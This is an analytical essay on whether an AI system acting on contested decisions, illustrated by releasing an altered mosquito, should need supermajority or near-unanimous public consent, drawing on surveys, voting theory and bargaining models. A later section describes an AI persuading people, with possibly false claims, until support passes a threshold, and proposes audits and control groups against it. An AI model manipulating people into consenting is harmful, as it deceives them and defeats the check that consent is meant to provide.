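In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 US adults to help pick rules for an AI chatbot (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants voted on existing rules or added their own. Consenting to a chatbot's rules is a small matter, and a US sample could not represent people elsewhere.

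OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) later covered more countries, surveying about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts on which people's values differ. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, and participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time.

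That figure is an average over many judgments, so it doesn't show that the Model Spec would pass an 80% threshold. If each person accepted each of ten rules with probability 80%, independently, only 11% of people would accept all ten. Agreement was also uneven, high on honesty and fairness but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adds that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

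The same participants explained what they wanted from an answer. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the results in *CoVal* as a dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. People rated criteria from −10 to +10. On a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, the crowd favoured both leaving out religious commentary unless the user asked for it and including the Islamic context.

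The dataset cannot show near-unanimity on any one criterion. Each prompt had about 17 raters, so even if all 17 favoured a criterion, that would show only that support exceeds 84%. When participants wrote a criterion themselves, nobody else rated it. An average rating can also hide a strong objection. Nine ratings of +8 and one of −10 average 6.2, which looks like solid approval even though one of the ten raters objected as strongly as the scale allowed.

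Hitzig and colleagues then tested how well scores built from the criteria predicted people's rankings of new answers. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of the pairs, but an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. So an AI can predict the combined ranking quite well and still be wrong about what many individuals prefer.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* come closer to asking people what they would permit. Each round surveys roughly 1,000 people in dozens of countries. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in the sixth round, about eight in ten preferred an AI that asks before acting on high-stakes matters like money and medical care, even if it works more slowly. That strong support for consent would still fall short of a 90% threshold. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step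 in when it makes an error.

Protecting children also draws wide agreement. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI and 80.7% thought AI was a valuable educational tool. Other questions divide people by where they live. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that agreement on a question about AI's effect on personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. Refusals that cluster like this are correlated, so a larger sample does not average them out.

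Participants' own statements won less agreement in the eighth round, on sharing the wealth that AI creates. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* quotes reasons for preferring guaranteed jobs or a guaranteed income. Most won about 60% agreement, and the most popular, from someone who could not decide, won 72%. Some of the shortfall may come from how votes are estimated. The Dialogues run on Remesh, where people vote on one another's opinions. Nobody votes on everything, so Remesh infers the missing votes, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80%, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). If a fifth of the inferred votes were wrong at random, a statement that everyone accepted would show only 80% agreement among those votes.

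The organisations chose which findings to highlight, so these do not show what share of all statements would pass a given threshold. The Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026), however, lists every statement with its votes. Of its 20 statements, 12 reached 80% agreement, six reached 90%, and one, that people dealing with a government service should always be able to reach a real person, reached 95%. Participants could also pass, and leaving passes out of the count raises the number of statements at 95% from one to eight, so how the organisers count passes matters more here than lowering the threshold from 95% to 90%.

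Only 61 people took part, at a conference in Oxford, and each statement drew about 28 votes. That is too few to show 90% support in a wider population, even if all 28 had agreed. It is still useful to see which statements did well.

### Whether any of this would decide the mosquito case

At the conference, 93% agreed that people should be told when AI helps make a decision about their benefits, housing or health, and 85% agreed that communities should have a voice in how local schools and hospitals use AI. Hardly anyone has to give anything up to agree with these principles, and an AI could follow both whether it released the mosquito or kept it in the laboratory.

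Agreement fell when a statement involved a tradeoff. Only 49% thought families caring for someone with a serious illness should be offered imperfect AI tools, and 35% disagreed. Support was 94% in one of the three opinion groups the software identified and zero in another. The parents and the fishers face a harder version of that question, because an imperfect remedy for malaria would also affect people who never asked for it.

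A Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 1,000 people about using AI to understand animals is the closest in subject to the wetlands. It found that 85% strongly preferred strict rules for the technology. But "strict rules" might mean five years of field trials to some of them and a ban to others, so the 85% would probably split if they had to choose.

The wording of the choice matters too. In the eighth Global Dialogue, 57% wanted free public services for their community if AI automates many jobs, and only 10% wanted cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. People might likewise favour ending malaria with a new mosquito but oppose letting their own health ministry release it.

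Offering a middle answer lowers agreement further. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of Americans' views on AI. In one of them, 37% chose the middle option, so neither side could have exceeded 63%.

None of these surveys covered releasing an altered species, and people who had months to study the wetlands might answer differently from people who had a few minutes. But on present evidence, a 90% threshold would let an AI adopt some general principles and very few contested actions. If its designers had it work out the mosquito decision from the principles that passed, the AI or its programmers would still have to settle the question the vote was meant to settle, because "give communities a voice" doesn't specify how many fishers it takes to stop a release.

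## Does AI make near-unanimous agreement cheaper to reach?

Buchanan and Tullock stopped short of unanimity because agreement takes time and bargaining, and AI could reduce both. An AI could put a proposal to millions of people at once, answer their questions in their own languages and have a new draft ready the next morning. In the square-root example, where c is the difficulty of reaching agreement and S is the loss to the outvoted, the best threshold rises from 80% to 98% if c falls from 1 to 0.01 and S stays at 25.

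The lowest possible total cost also falls, from 10 to 1. A group that kept its old 80% threshold would bear a cost of about 5, nearly all of it from decisions that members opposed. Easier consultation is therefore a reason to raise existing thresholds. It is also a reason to decide more things together, because a collective decision is now worthwhile whenever leaving the matter to individuals would cost each person more than 1. People who would rather be left alone may object to having more matters decided collectively.

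These figures assume that enough time or money will win over anybody. Some outliers will refuse every version of a proposal, however cheaply the AI can ask them. Let e be their share of the population. Decision costs then grow without limit as x, the share the group can do without, approaches e, and the total and its lowest point become

$$T(x) = Sx + \frac{c}{x-e}, \qquad x = e + \sqrt{c/S}.$$

If 5% of people will always refuse, cutting c from 1 to 0.01 raises the best threshold from 75% to 93%, and reducing c further cannot raise it past 95%. AI therefore helps most where there is a proposal people would agree to but nobody has found it yet.

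### Searching for a proposal that everyone accepts

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, worked out how many questions such a search takes. In their model, n people face a menu of m options. Person i gives option j a value u<sub>ij</sub> between 0 and 1, and has a minimum τ<sub>i</sub> below which they refuse. The minimum might be the value they put on the present arrangement. The search program knows none of these numbers. It can propose a single option or a *lottery*, which gives each option j a probability x<sub>j</sub>, and the person answers only yes or no. They say yes when

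$$\sum_j x_j u_{ij} \ge \tau_i .$$

The program has to find a lottery that everyone accepts or prove that none exists. Choo and colleagues give an example with three people and three options, in which the lottery picks option 1 with probability 0.25, option 2 with 0.60 and option 3 with 0.15.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
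| Person 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Person 2 refuses the first option, person 3 the second and person 1 the third, so no single option gets everyone's agreement. But all three accept the lottery, because it gives each of them a high enough chance of getting an option they like.

The program first presents each option alone to learn whether a person will accept it. It then mixes an option the person refused with one they accepted, and keeps halving the range of proportions until it finds the one at which the answer changes. For instance, person 3 refuses option 2 but accepts option 3, and will accept a mixture of the two if option 3 has a probability of at least 12.5%. A few of these proportions are enough to determine which mixtures the person will accept. Finding them takes on the order of m log(1/ε) questions, where ε is the smallest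 difference in value that the program has to detect.

The program doesn't need every person's boundary. It can propose a lottery, ask people in turn until one refuses, learn that person's boundary, and propose a new lottery that respects all the boundaries it knows. In the worst case this takes

$$O\big(n^2 + nm\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

questions, where O means "at most, up to a constant factor". A version that samples people at random, and gives more weight to those who refused earlier proposals, needs on average

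$$O\big(nm\log n + \min\{n,\, m^3\log n\}\cdot m\log(1/\varepsilon)\big).$$

With a short menu and a large population, this version learns the full boundaries of only a tiny fraction of people. It still asks everybody something. Choo and colleagues prove that any method that is always right needs at least on the order of

$$(n-\min\{n,m\}) + (\min\{n,m\}-1)\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

questions in the worst case. For a large population that is roughly one question per person, since anyone the program skips might be the one who refuses.

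Prediction can bring the search close to that minimum. If an AI guesses an acceptable lottery correctly, the program needs only n questions to confirm it, and it can still reach the right answer after a wrong guess. This partly answers Farzulla's objection that a prediction is not consent, because people's own answers would still determine whether a lottery proposed on the basis of the AI's predictions is adopted.

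Choo and colleagues set aside the possibility that people answer strategically, which matters here because a person can gain by doing so. Person 3 needs option 3 to have a probability of at least 12.5%. If person 3 refused every lottery that gave it less than 22.5%, there would still be a lottery that the other two accept, so person 3 would gain by pretending to need more. A program that receives only yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish this holdout from someone who sincerely wants a higher probability.

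### Why a lower threshold can make the search harder

If no lottery satisfies everyone, the program can look for one that satisfies as many people as possible. Choo and colleagues prove that this problem is *NP-hard*, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. It stays hard even if the program already has everyone's values and minimums, and even if every value is 0 or 1.

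Under unanimity, the program has to satisfy every boundary at once, which linear programming, a standard technique, does quickly. Below unanimity, it also has to choose whom to leave out. There are about 17 trillion ways to leave 10 people out of a group of 100, and each may allow a different set of lotteries. The proof shows that a program that could always make this choice well could also solve the famously hard problem of finding a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another.

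Failure is also easier to prove under unanimity. If nothing satisfies everyone, there is always a group of people, no larger than the number of options, whose demands conflict. With three options, the AI could name at most three people, and everybody could check that no lottery satisfies all of them. A failed search for 90% agreement has no such short proof, so people may have to trust the AI when it reports that it found nothing better.

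Relaxing unanimity reduces bargaining but can make the search for a proposal harder. With only three or four options, a computer can try every relevant combination of boundaries, even for a large group. The search becomes difficult when the AI can adjust hundreds of details, which is also when a clever compromise is most likely to exist. Checking whether a given proposal passes is easy at any threshold because it only requires counting supporters. The AI's designers could settle for a proposal that at least 90% of people support instead of looking for the one with the most support, but an AI that stops at the first such proposal also chooses which people to leave out.

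### When a lottery is no compromise

Choo and colleagues consider choices that a system makes repeatedly. A company might send 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier AI model and 10% to a more robust one. Everyone affected then experiences something close to the average of the two, and a safety team that would block using only the riskier model might accept the mixture.

The case for a lottery is much weaker when the AI acts only once and nobody can undo the action. In the three-person example, person 3 has an 85% chance of getting an option they value at 0.2, below their minimum of 0.3. Whichever option the draw selects, at least one person gets something they would have refused on its own, with no later draw to make up for it.

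A 60% chance of releasing the mosquito would therefore do little for the fishers, because the trait either spreads through the wetlands or doesn't. A fisher might still accept a lottery as a fair way to break a deadlock, as people accept a coin toss, and that would be real consent to the procedure. But a fisher who thinks nobody may alter the wetlands without their permission would presumably refuse any chance of it, and the model can't represent that refusal because it averages good and bad outcomes. The AI would do better to look for a different action, such as trying a version of the mosquito that dies out after a few generations.

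### Statements that AI writes for a group

Other tools search for wording that a group can agree on. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues published the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Members write down their opinions, and a language model turns these into 16 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The system repeats this until it has four winners. The members then rank those four themselves, and the same voting rule picks the final statement. In a test with a citizens' assembly, groups that used the machine moved closer to a common position.

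The Schulze voting rule follows majority preferences. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and voters see no difference among the neutral statements, the insult wins. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average, but this does not guarantee that the minority in any particular group is protected.

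Chooi and colleagues propose a rule based on the proportional veto core, under which a group's power to rule out statements grows with its size. Their procedure is simple. A language model generates a pool of statements. The program then picks a person at random, asks which remaining statement they like least and removes it, and continues until one is left. To come within ε of the guarantee with probability 1 − δ, it needs on the order of

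$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

statements and about as many questions, however large the population. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives about 10,800 of each, for a town or for the whole world.

Choo and colleagues need at least one question per person because a single refusal counts. Chooi and colleagues tolerate a small error, so a sample is enough. However, their procedure always produces a winner, even when most people would reject it, so it can choose what to put to a vote but can't replace the vote. Its early questions would also ask someone to find the worst of thousands of statements, so in practice an AI model of that person would probably have to answer.

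Chooi and colleagues used a language model to simulate 100 invented voters, who ranked 100 statements on each of six topics. They gave each method a sample of 20 voters and 20 statements, then scored the chosen statement by how much slack it needed to satisfy the guarantee, so 0 is best. On abortion, the veto method averaged 0.0008, the Schulze rule 0.011 and a statement picked at random 0.061. Compromises written by a language model that saw the sample's rankings averaged 0.003.

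That last result depended on the voters resembling the general public. When all the invented voters were conservatives, the language model's compromises on abortion averaged 0.198, slightly worse than picking a statement at random, while the veto method stayed close to 0. A fishing community also differs from the general public, so an AI that drafts a compromise based on what people generally find reasonable could miss what the fishers care about. The fishers would need a way to veto its draft.

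### Agents that bargain for people

AI might also make bargaining itself easier. *The Coasean Singularity*, a study of markets in which AI agents act for people, expects these agents to dramatically cut transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding a partner, negotiating and enforcing the deal. The economist Ronald Coase saw transaction costs as the main obstacle to private settlements. Obadia (2026), in a plan for research funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, writes that AI is already "collapsing" these costs, and imagines agents that negotiate for people and verify that others keep their word.

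Krier describes how this might work in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In his example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building, and the developer's agent must find a price that every nearby homeowner would accept. The homeowners' agents form a club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays every owner the same amount. Krier argues that owners would have no reason to exaggerate, because a higher figure could prevent the deal but wouldn't raise their own payment.

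That is true of most owners but not of the one who asks for the most. Suppose three owners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £50,000, and the developer would pay each of them up to £90,000. If all three have to agree, the common price is £50,000. But the third owner can ask for £80,000, and then everyone receives £80,000. If two out of three are enough, the price falls to £20,000 and the third owner's figure no longer affects it. This stops the third owner from holding out for more, but if they sincerely valued the view at £50,000, they now get only £20,000 for it. Easier bargaining therefore still leaves a choice between allowing holdouts and letting some people be outvoted.

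Krier also suggests that holdouts who name an extreme price could pay a tax on it, and that a coalition that blocks a project could have to reimburse everyone who would have gained. In the wetlands case, the fishers would have to pay for the malaria. Only a rich group could then afford to refuse, and an outlier with a sincere objection would pay as much as a holdout. Krier accepts that the result depends on who holds which rights at the start, and that assigning those rights is a collective choice agents cannot make for people. He would also give everyone an equal vote on basic community decisions, whatever their wealth, and leave catastrophic risks to the state because nobody can put a price on them.

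Faster agents do not eliminate the work of reaching agreement among billions either. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how many messages N rational agents need before their estimates on a set of questions nearly match. Its protocol is guaranteed to finish within a number of messages that includes a term growing as N⁷, so doubling the number of agents multiplies that term by 128. This is an upper limit for a hard version of the problem, and people can accept a proposal without agreeing on their estimates. But Nayebi also proves that some of this communication is necessary even for agents with unlimited computing power. Agents can also refuse as easily as they can agree, and Krier worries that they might enable local obstruction on an unprecedented scale.

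### Agreement that the AI produces

The most serious objection to this is that an AI used to gather agreement can also persuade people to agree. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with almost 7,000 people to compare AI systems with human persuaders. In text conversations about British policy, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

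Effects of this size could carry a proposal over a high threshold. If 81% of people favoured releasing the mosquito and the AI won over 48% of the other 19%, support would pass 90%. People may hold firmer views about wild species than about the policies in the study, and some of the study's participants who switched might have changed their answers anyway. But if support started at 87%, the AI would need to win over only about 23% of the rest.

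A consent rule needs some persuasion, such as the kind that corrects false beliefs. The woman who has heard that the mosquito spreads a worse fever should learn that it doesn't. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were more persuaded when a persuader made more factual claims, about equally whether the claims were true or false, and that they could hardly tell when the persuader had made things up. So voters' own judgement is a poor check on whether the AI informed or misled them.

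A second experiment looks more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved support by about 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero on that measure, though a broader scale showed a small effect. One openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. The chatbot had few chances to make the hidden arguments, and 40% of the people meant to receive them never did. Those given the persuasive chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

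This is reassuring about chatbots that people use for recipes and homework, but less so about an AI that asks for consent. That AI has to raise the subject with everyone and can easily justify a long conversation, so its situation is much more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of hints. Even 1 point can matter when support is near the threshold.

### Protecting the count

Labeling arguments as AI-generated would probably not make them less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not reduce the persuasiveness of policy messages, although most participants believed the labels.

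Limiting how the AI talks does more. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. It was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so these limits alone would not make the count neutral. The designers could also have a separate body ask the questions and count the answers, instead of the AI proposing the action. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, in which outsiders give a chatbot the same prompts over time to see whether its answers have become more political. Auditors could do the same with an AI that explains a proposal, posing as different people, such as a worried parent or a worried fisher.

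The counting body could measure the AI's influence directly by using a comparison group. It would choose 1,000 people at random, keep the AI away from them and give them a short account written jointly by supporters and opponents. If 82% of this group accept the release, compared with 91% of the people who talked to the AI, the AI probably caused much of the difference. It may have misled people or corrected real mistakes, so a gap that wide should stop the action until somebody has examined what the AI told them.

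Counting support twice would also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the support it had won for the mosquito faded at the same rate, the 90% would fall to about 82%, and a second count would show the drop. The second count could come after the action if people can reverse the policy, but for the mosquito it would have to come before.

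All these protections take time and money, so they offset part of what AI saved. If they raised c from 0.01 to 0.25, the best threshold in the simple example would fall from 98% to 90%. Most of the increase in c would come from the wait between the two counts.

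## When is a supermajority better than a simple majority?

AI may make high thresholds easier to reach, but that alone doesn't make them better than 50%. A strong argument for simple majority starts with a person Buchanan and Tullock imagined, who chooses a voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on.

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how often each voting rule would disappoint a committee member, either by rejecting a proposal they support or by imposing one they oppose. He assumed that every member is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, that members decide independently, and that both disappointments are equally bad. He conjectured that simple majority makes disappointment least likely under these assumptions. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved this for committees of any size.

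In a committee of five, a member gets their way this often:

| Votes needed | When in favour | When opposed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 4 of 5 | 31% | 94% | 62.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 6% | 100% | 53% |

Requiring four votes instead of three protects a member from many more unwanted proposals, but it blocks even more of the proposals they wanted.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) gives a short proof that simple majority satisfies the most people on average. If 60 people out of 100 want a proposal, passing it satisfies 60 people and rejecting it satisfies 40. Whatever the split, siding with the larger group satisfies more people. Simple majority always does this, while any other rule sometimes sides with the smaller group.

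Schmitz and Tröger (2010) point out in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* that this proof works however closely people's opinions move together, as long as everyone cares equally. The proof also doesn't require people to be evenly divided. The theorem is therefore harder to dismiss than Rae's list of assumptions suggests.

General caution doesn't justify a higher threshold either. Suppose each of 100 people has only a 1% chance of wanting any given change, so they nearly always prefer things as they are. The threshold still matters only when many of them turn out to want the change. If 60 do, any one person is more likely to be among the 60 than the 40, and so is more likely to want the change to pass.

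The advantage of simple majority over a higher threshold depends on how evenly people split. Rae's voters decide by coin toss, so in a population of eight billion they split almost evenly on every proposal, and a person would get their way 50.0004% of the time under simple majority and 50% under unanimity. Suppose instead that half of all proposals have 80% support and the other half have 80% opposition. Simple majority then satisfies 80% of people every time. A 90% threshold blocks every proposal, which satisfies 20% of people when the proposal is popular and 80% when it is unpopular, or 50% on average.

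People disagree about the voting rule when some expect to want changes more often than others. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, four people each have a 1% chance of wanting a change and six each have a 99% chance. The four prefer a threshold of eight votes out of ten, and the six prefer a threshold of four. Someone who asks for a supermajority may do so only because they expect to oppose changes more often than others in the group.

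This disagreement matters once people can vote on the rule itself. Barbera and Jackson describe how California required a two-thirds vote for school bonds until 2000 but let a simple majority change that requirement. That year, 53.4% of voters lowered it to 55%. An AI's supermajority rule would be just as easy to weaken if a simple majority could amend it.

### When opponents lose more than supporters gain

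The case for simple majority depends on everyone caring equally about the outcome. Rae set aside differences in intensity because he thought theory could not account for them. He allowed that a conservative might mind an unwanted change more than the failure of a change they wanted.

Suppose each supporter of an action gains G and each opponent loses L. If a share s of the people are in favour, the action raises the total when

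$$sG > (1-s)L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

| Each opponent loses | Support must exceed |
|---|---|
| as much as each supporter gains | 50% |
| 3 times as much | 75% |
| 9 times as much | 90% |
| 19 times as much | 95% |
| 99 times as much | 99% |

*On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) derives the same formula for a union of countries and uses it to work out what ratio of harm to benefit would justify an actual threshold. The European Union's Nice Treaty of 2000 required 73.9% of the weighted votes in the Council of Ministers, which would be the best threshold if unwanted changes hurt about three times as much as wanted ones helped. The 65% in the draft constitution of 2003 implies a ratio of about 1.86. Nobody measured these ratios. Loss aversion, the common tendency to feel a loss more sharply than an equal gain, may partly explain a ratio of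 three.

A 90% threshold therefore makes sense only if each opponent loses much more than each supporter gains, and the formula is sensitive to how those gains and losses are estimated. In the earlier example of a region of 1,000 people, 900 townspeople favour releasing the mosquito and 100 fishers oppose it. If each townsperson gains 1 and each fisher loses 9, total gains and losses are both 900, so 90% support only breaks even. But the release helps some townspeople far more than others. If 30 of them are parents whose child would otherwise die, and each of those parents gains 100 while the other townspeople still gain 1, the average gain rises to 4.3 and the break-even point falls to 68%.

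The formula can also set the threshold below 50%. If each supporter gains three times what each opponent loses, the action raises the total with just over 25% in favour. Anyone who uses the formula to defend a 90% threshold in one case must accept a 26% threshold in another, or give a further reason why the AI should not impose a loss on three people to help one. An opponent's loss may also be so large that no threshold is high enough.

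Adding up gains and losses also requires a common scale for different people, a difficulty Farzulla also met in weighting stakes. Barberà and Jackson acknowledge this problem, and for part of their analysis they treat everyone's stake as equal. Schmitz and Tröger avoid it by assuming that people choose the rule before they know which side they will be on, so each person only weighs two possible futures of their own. That assumption doesn't hold for people around the wetlands, who already know whether they fish.

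### Why not ask people how much they care?

The AI could ask everyone how much they stand to gain or lose and add up the answers, but people would have a reason to exaggerate. Schmitz and Tröger prove that if a rule treats everyone alike, involves no payments and always makes honesty each person's best strategy, its result can depend only on how many people are in favour, not on how much they say they stand to gain or lose. A threshold is therefore a rough substitute for honest information about the size of those gains and losses, which a vote can't collect.

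A supermajority can be better than a simple majority. Schmitz and Tröger show that simple majority can be improved on when members of the minority tend to care more than members of the majority. Suppose ten people split six to four. If the six win, they gain 1 each and the four lose 2 each. The total gain is 6 and the total loss is 8, so siding with the six leaves the group 2 worse off than siding with the four.

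Schmitz and Tröger propose tossing a coin unless the majority is large enough. In their model, the majority is equally likely to prefer either option, so keeping the default in every close vote sides with the minority as often as with the majority. On average, this does as well as tossing a coin. An ordinary supermajority rule therefore brings the same benefit, even if people mind unwanted changes no more than missing out on changes they want.

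An AI that predicted how much people care, instead of asking them, would avoid the problem of people exaggerating. It could then compare the totals directly and would not need a threshold for this purpose. But everybody would have to trust the scale it used to compare the value of a child's life with that of a fishery.

Ordinary elections partly reflect how strongly people feel, because voting takes effort. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* examines large elections in which people may stay at home. Suppose 90% of people favour one option, and the other 10% care at least nine times as strongly. The 10% then turn out at nine or more times the rate of the rest and win under simple majority. For example, if 5% of the 900 townspeople vote, they cast 45 votes, and the fishers win if at least 46 of their 100 vote. In this setting, simple majority is the only threshold from 50% upwards that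 reliably picks the option with the higher total. A higher threshold would give extra weight to a minority whose strong feelings already raise its turnout.

A supermajority therefore makes more sense for an AI that counts or predicts everyone's answer than for one that counts only the people who come to vote. If answering takes one tap on a phone, the townsperson who hardly cares counts as much as the fisher. Turnout is also a biased measure of how much people care, because a parent who can't leave a sick child may not get to vote, however much they care.

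### Majorities that go round in circles

A separate argument for a higher threshold applies when there are many plans to choose from. Suppose the AI could release the mosquito that spreads by itself, release a short-lived version every year, or hand out bed nets. Three equally large groups rank the plans differently. The fishers want no mosquitoes released, but prefer a single release to yearly ones.

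| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Spreading mosquito | Short-lived mosquito | Bed nets |
| Farmers | Short-lived mosquito | Bed nets | Spreading mosquito |
| Fishers | Bed nets | Spreading mosquito | Short-lived mosquito |

Two thirds of the people prefer the spreading mosquito to the short-lived mosquito, two thirds prefer the short-lived mosquito to bed nets, and two thirds prefer bed nets to the spreading mosquito. So whichever plan the AI adopts, two thirds of the people want to replace it with another.

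A threshold above two thirds stops this. In general, the economist Joseph Greenberg showed in 1979 that majorities choosing among m plans can't go round in circles if

$$q > \frac{m-1}{m}.$$

A circle of m plans involves m comparisons. Nobody with a consistent ranking can agree with all of them, because they would end up preferring a plan to itself. Each person therefore disagrees with at least one, so the shares of people who disagree with each comparison add up to at least 100%. At least one comparison must then have dissent of 1/m or more. If the threshold allows less dissent than that, this comparison fails and the circle cannot form.

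Ruling out every possible voting cycle requires a threshold above 67% for three plans, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. An AI can easily design thousands of plans, so the threshold would have to be very close to unanimity.

Plans can also differ by degree, such as in how many mosquitoes to release and how far from the fishing grounds. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, explain Greenberg's result for such plans. If plans have d adjustable features and a rival needs more than d/(d + 1) of the votes to win, there is always a plan that no rival can beat. That fraction is two thirds for two features and three quarters for three. The worst case for two features is three people whose favourite plans form a triangle. For any plan inside the triangle, two of the three people will both prefer a plan closer to the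 side that joins their favourites.

Real disagreements may be milder than this. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) proved that a 64% threshold eliminates all cycles, however many features the plans have, if people's views are similar enough. In the simplest version, everyone prefers plans closer to their own favourite. The favourites cover a region without gaps and thin out towards its edges without forming separate clusters. No rival can then win 64% of the vote against the plan at the average of all the favourites. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) reached the same threshold under more general conditions.

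The figure comes from geometry. A rival plan attracts the people whose favourites lie closer to it than to the average plan. With two features, those people are all on one side of a straight line, and the average is on the other side. If favourites are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes, the share of people beyond such a line can't exceed

$$1-\left(\frac{d}{d+1}\right)^{d}.$$

The required majority is 50% for one feature, 56% for two and 58% for three. It rises towards 63.2% as features are added but never passes it, so 64% is always enough.

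The assumption about clusters is the weak point. If parents, farmers and fishers each favour a different plan, their preferences look much more like Greenberg's triangle than a single cluster. Crès and Ünver are more optimistic, because voters tend to judge many issues from a few broad ideological positions. They cite research in which two such dimensions explained 80 to 95% of the variation in US legislators' votes on most issues. When they linked a large number of issues to a few dimensions at random, even Greenberg's worst case nearly always had an average plan that no simple majority would replace. This result is more reassuring for party politics than for the mosquito decision, because a fisher's objection to losing the wetlands has little to do with left and right.

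A single yes-or-no vote between a proposal and the default can't go in circles, because there are only two options. But it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the proposal. Suppose all three groups prefer any of the three plans to doing nothing. Each plan would pass unanimously if the AI proposed it alone, so the AI would decide the outcome by choosing which one to propose. No threshold prevents this. To prevent it, people would have to vote on which plan to propose, and that vote could go in circles.

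### Whether losers can come back

Cycling may also help protect minorities. *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (McGann, 2004) argues that simple majority protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule, because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. A losing group can form a new majority by offering some of the winners better terms. The winners know this, so they have a reason not to treat anyone too badly.

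A supermajority requirement makes the status quo harder to change. It protects minorities who like the status quo at the expense of minorities who need it to change. For example, US senators held up civil rights bills for decades with the filibuster, a way of prolonging debate that only a supermajority can end. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, describes supermajority rules for legislation as protecting minorities' interests, though arguably not their rights.

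Raising the threshold can take power away from the smallest group. Suppose a council has three seats for parents, three for farmers and two for fishers. If five votes are enough, any two groups can form a majority, so the fishers are as useful an ally as either of the other groups. If the council needs six votes, the parents and farmers can pass a measure together and no other pair can, so nobody has to bargain with the fishers. If it needs seven, every group has a veto, so the fishers can block any change but can't repeal a policy that hurts them unless both other groups agree.

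Some evidence suggests that simple majority rule doesn't lead to harsh or unstable government. Parliaments in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway decide most matters by simple majority, with few outside vetoes, and have a long record of broad agreements between parties. But these countries also elect their parliaments by proportional representation, which may explain this record as much as simple majority rule does.

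McGann's argument is strongest when people can't tell in advance whom the default will favour. The effects of even a simple default, such as leaving the wetlands alone, can change. If the malaria parasite becomes resistant to the usual drugs, doing nothing becomes much worse than it was when people chose the threshold, but the same minority can still block the release.

When coalitions shift, the new majority can't restore what an irreversible decision has taken away. The fishers might win over most of the farmers a year after the release, but together they still couldn't undo it.

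McGann's own standard, the ability to overturn a bad outcome, is therefore a reason to require more than a simple majority for an action like this. The parents can return next year with better field trials or a different design if the vote fails, but the fishers can't reverse the action if it passes. A failed vote still does harm, because children will die during the delay.

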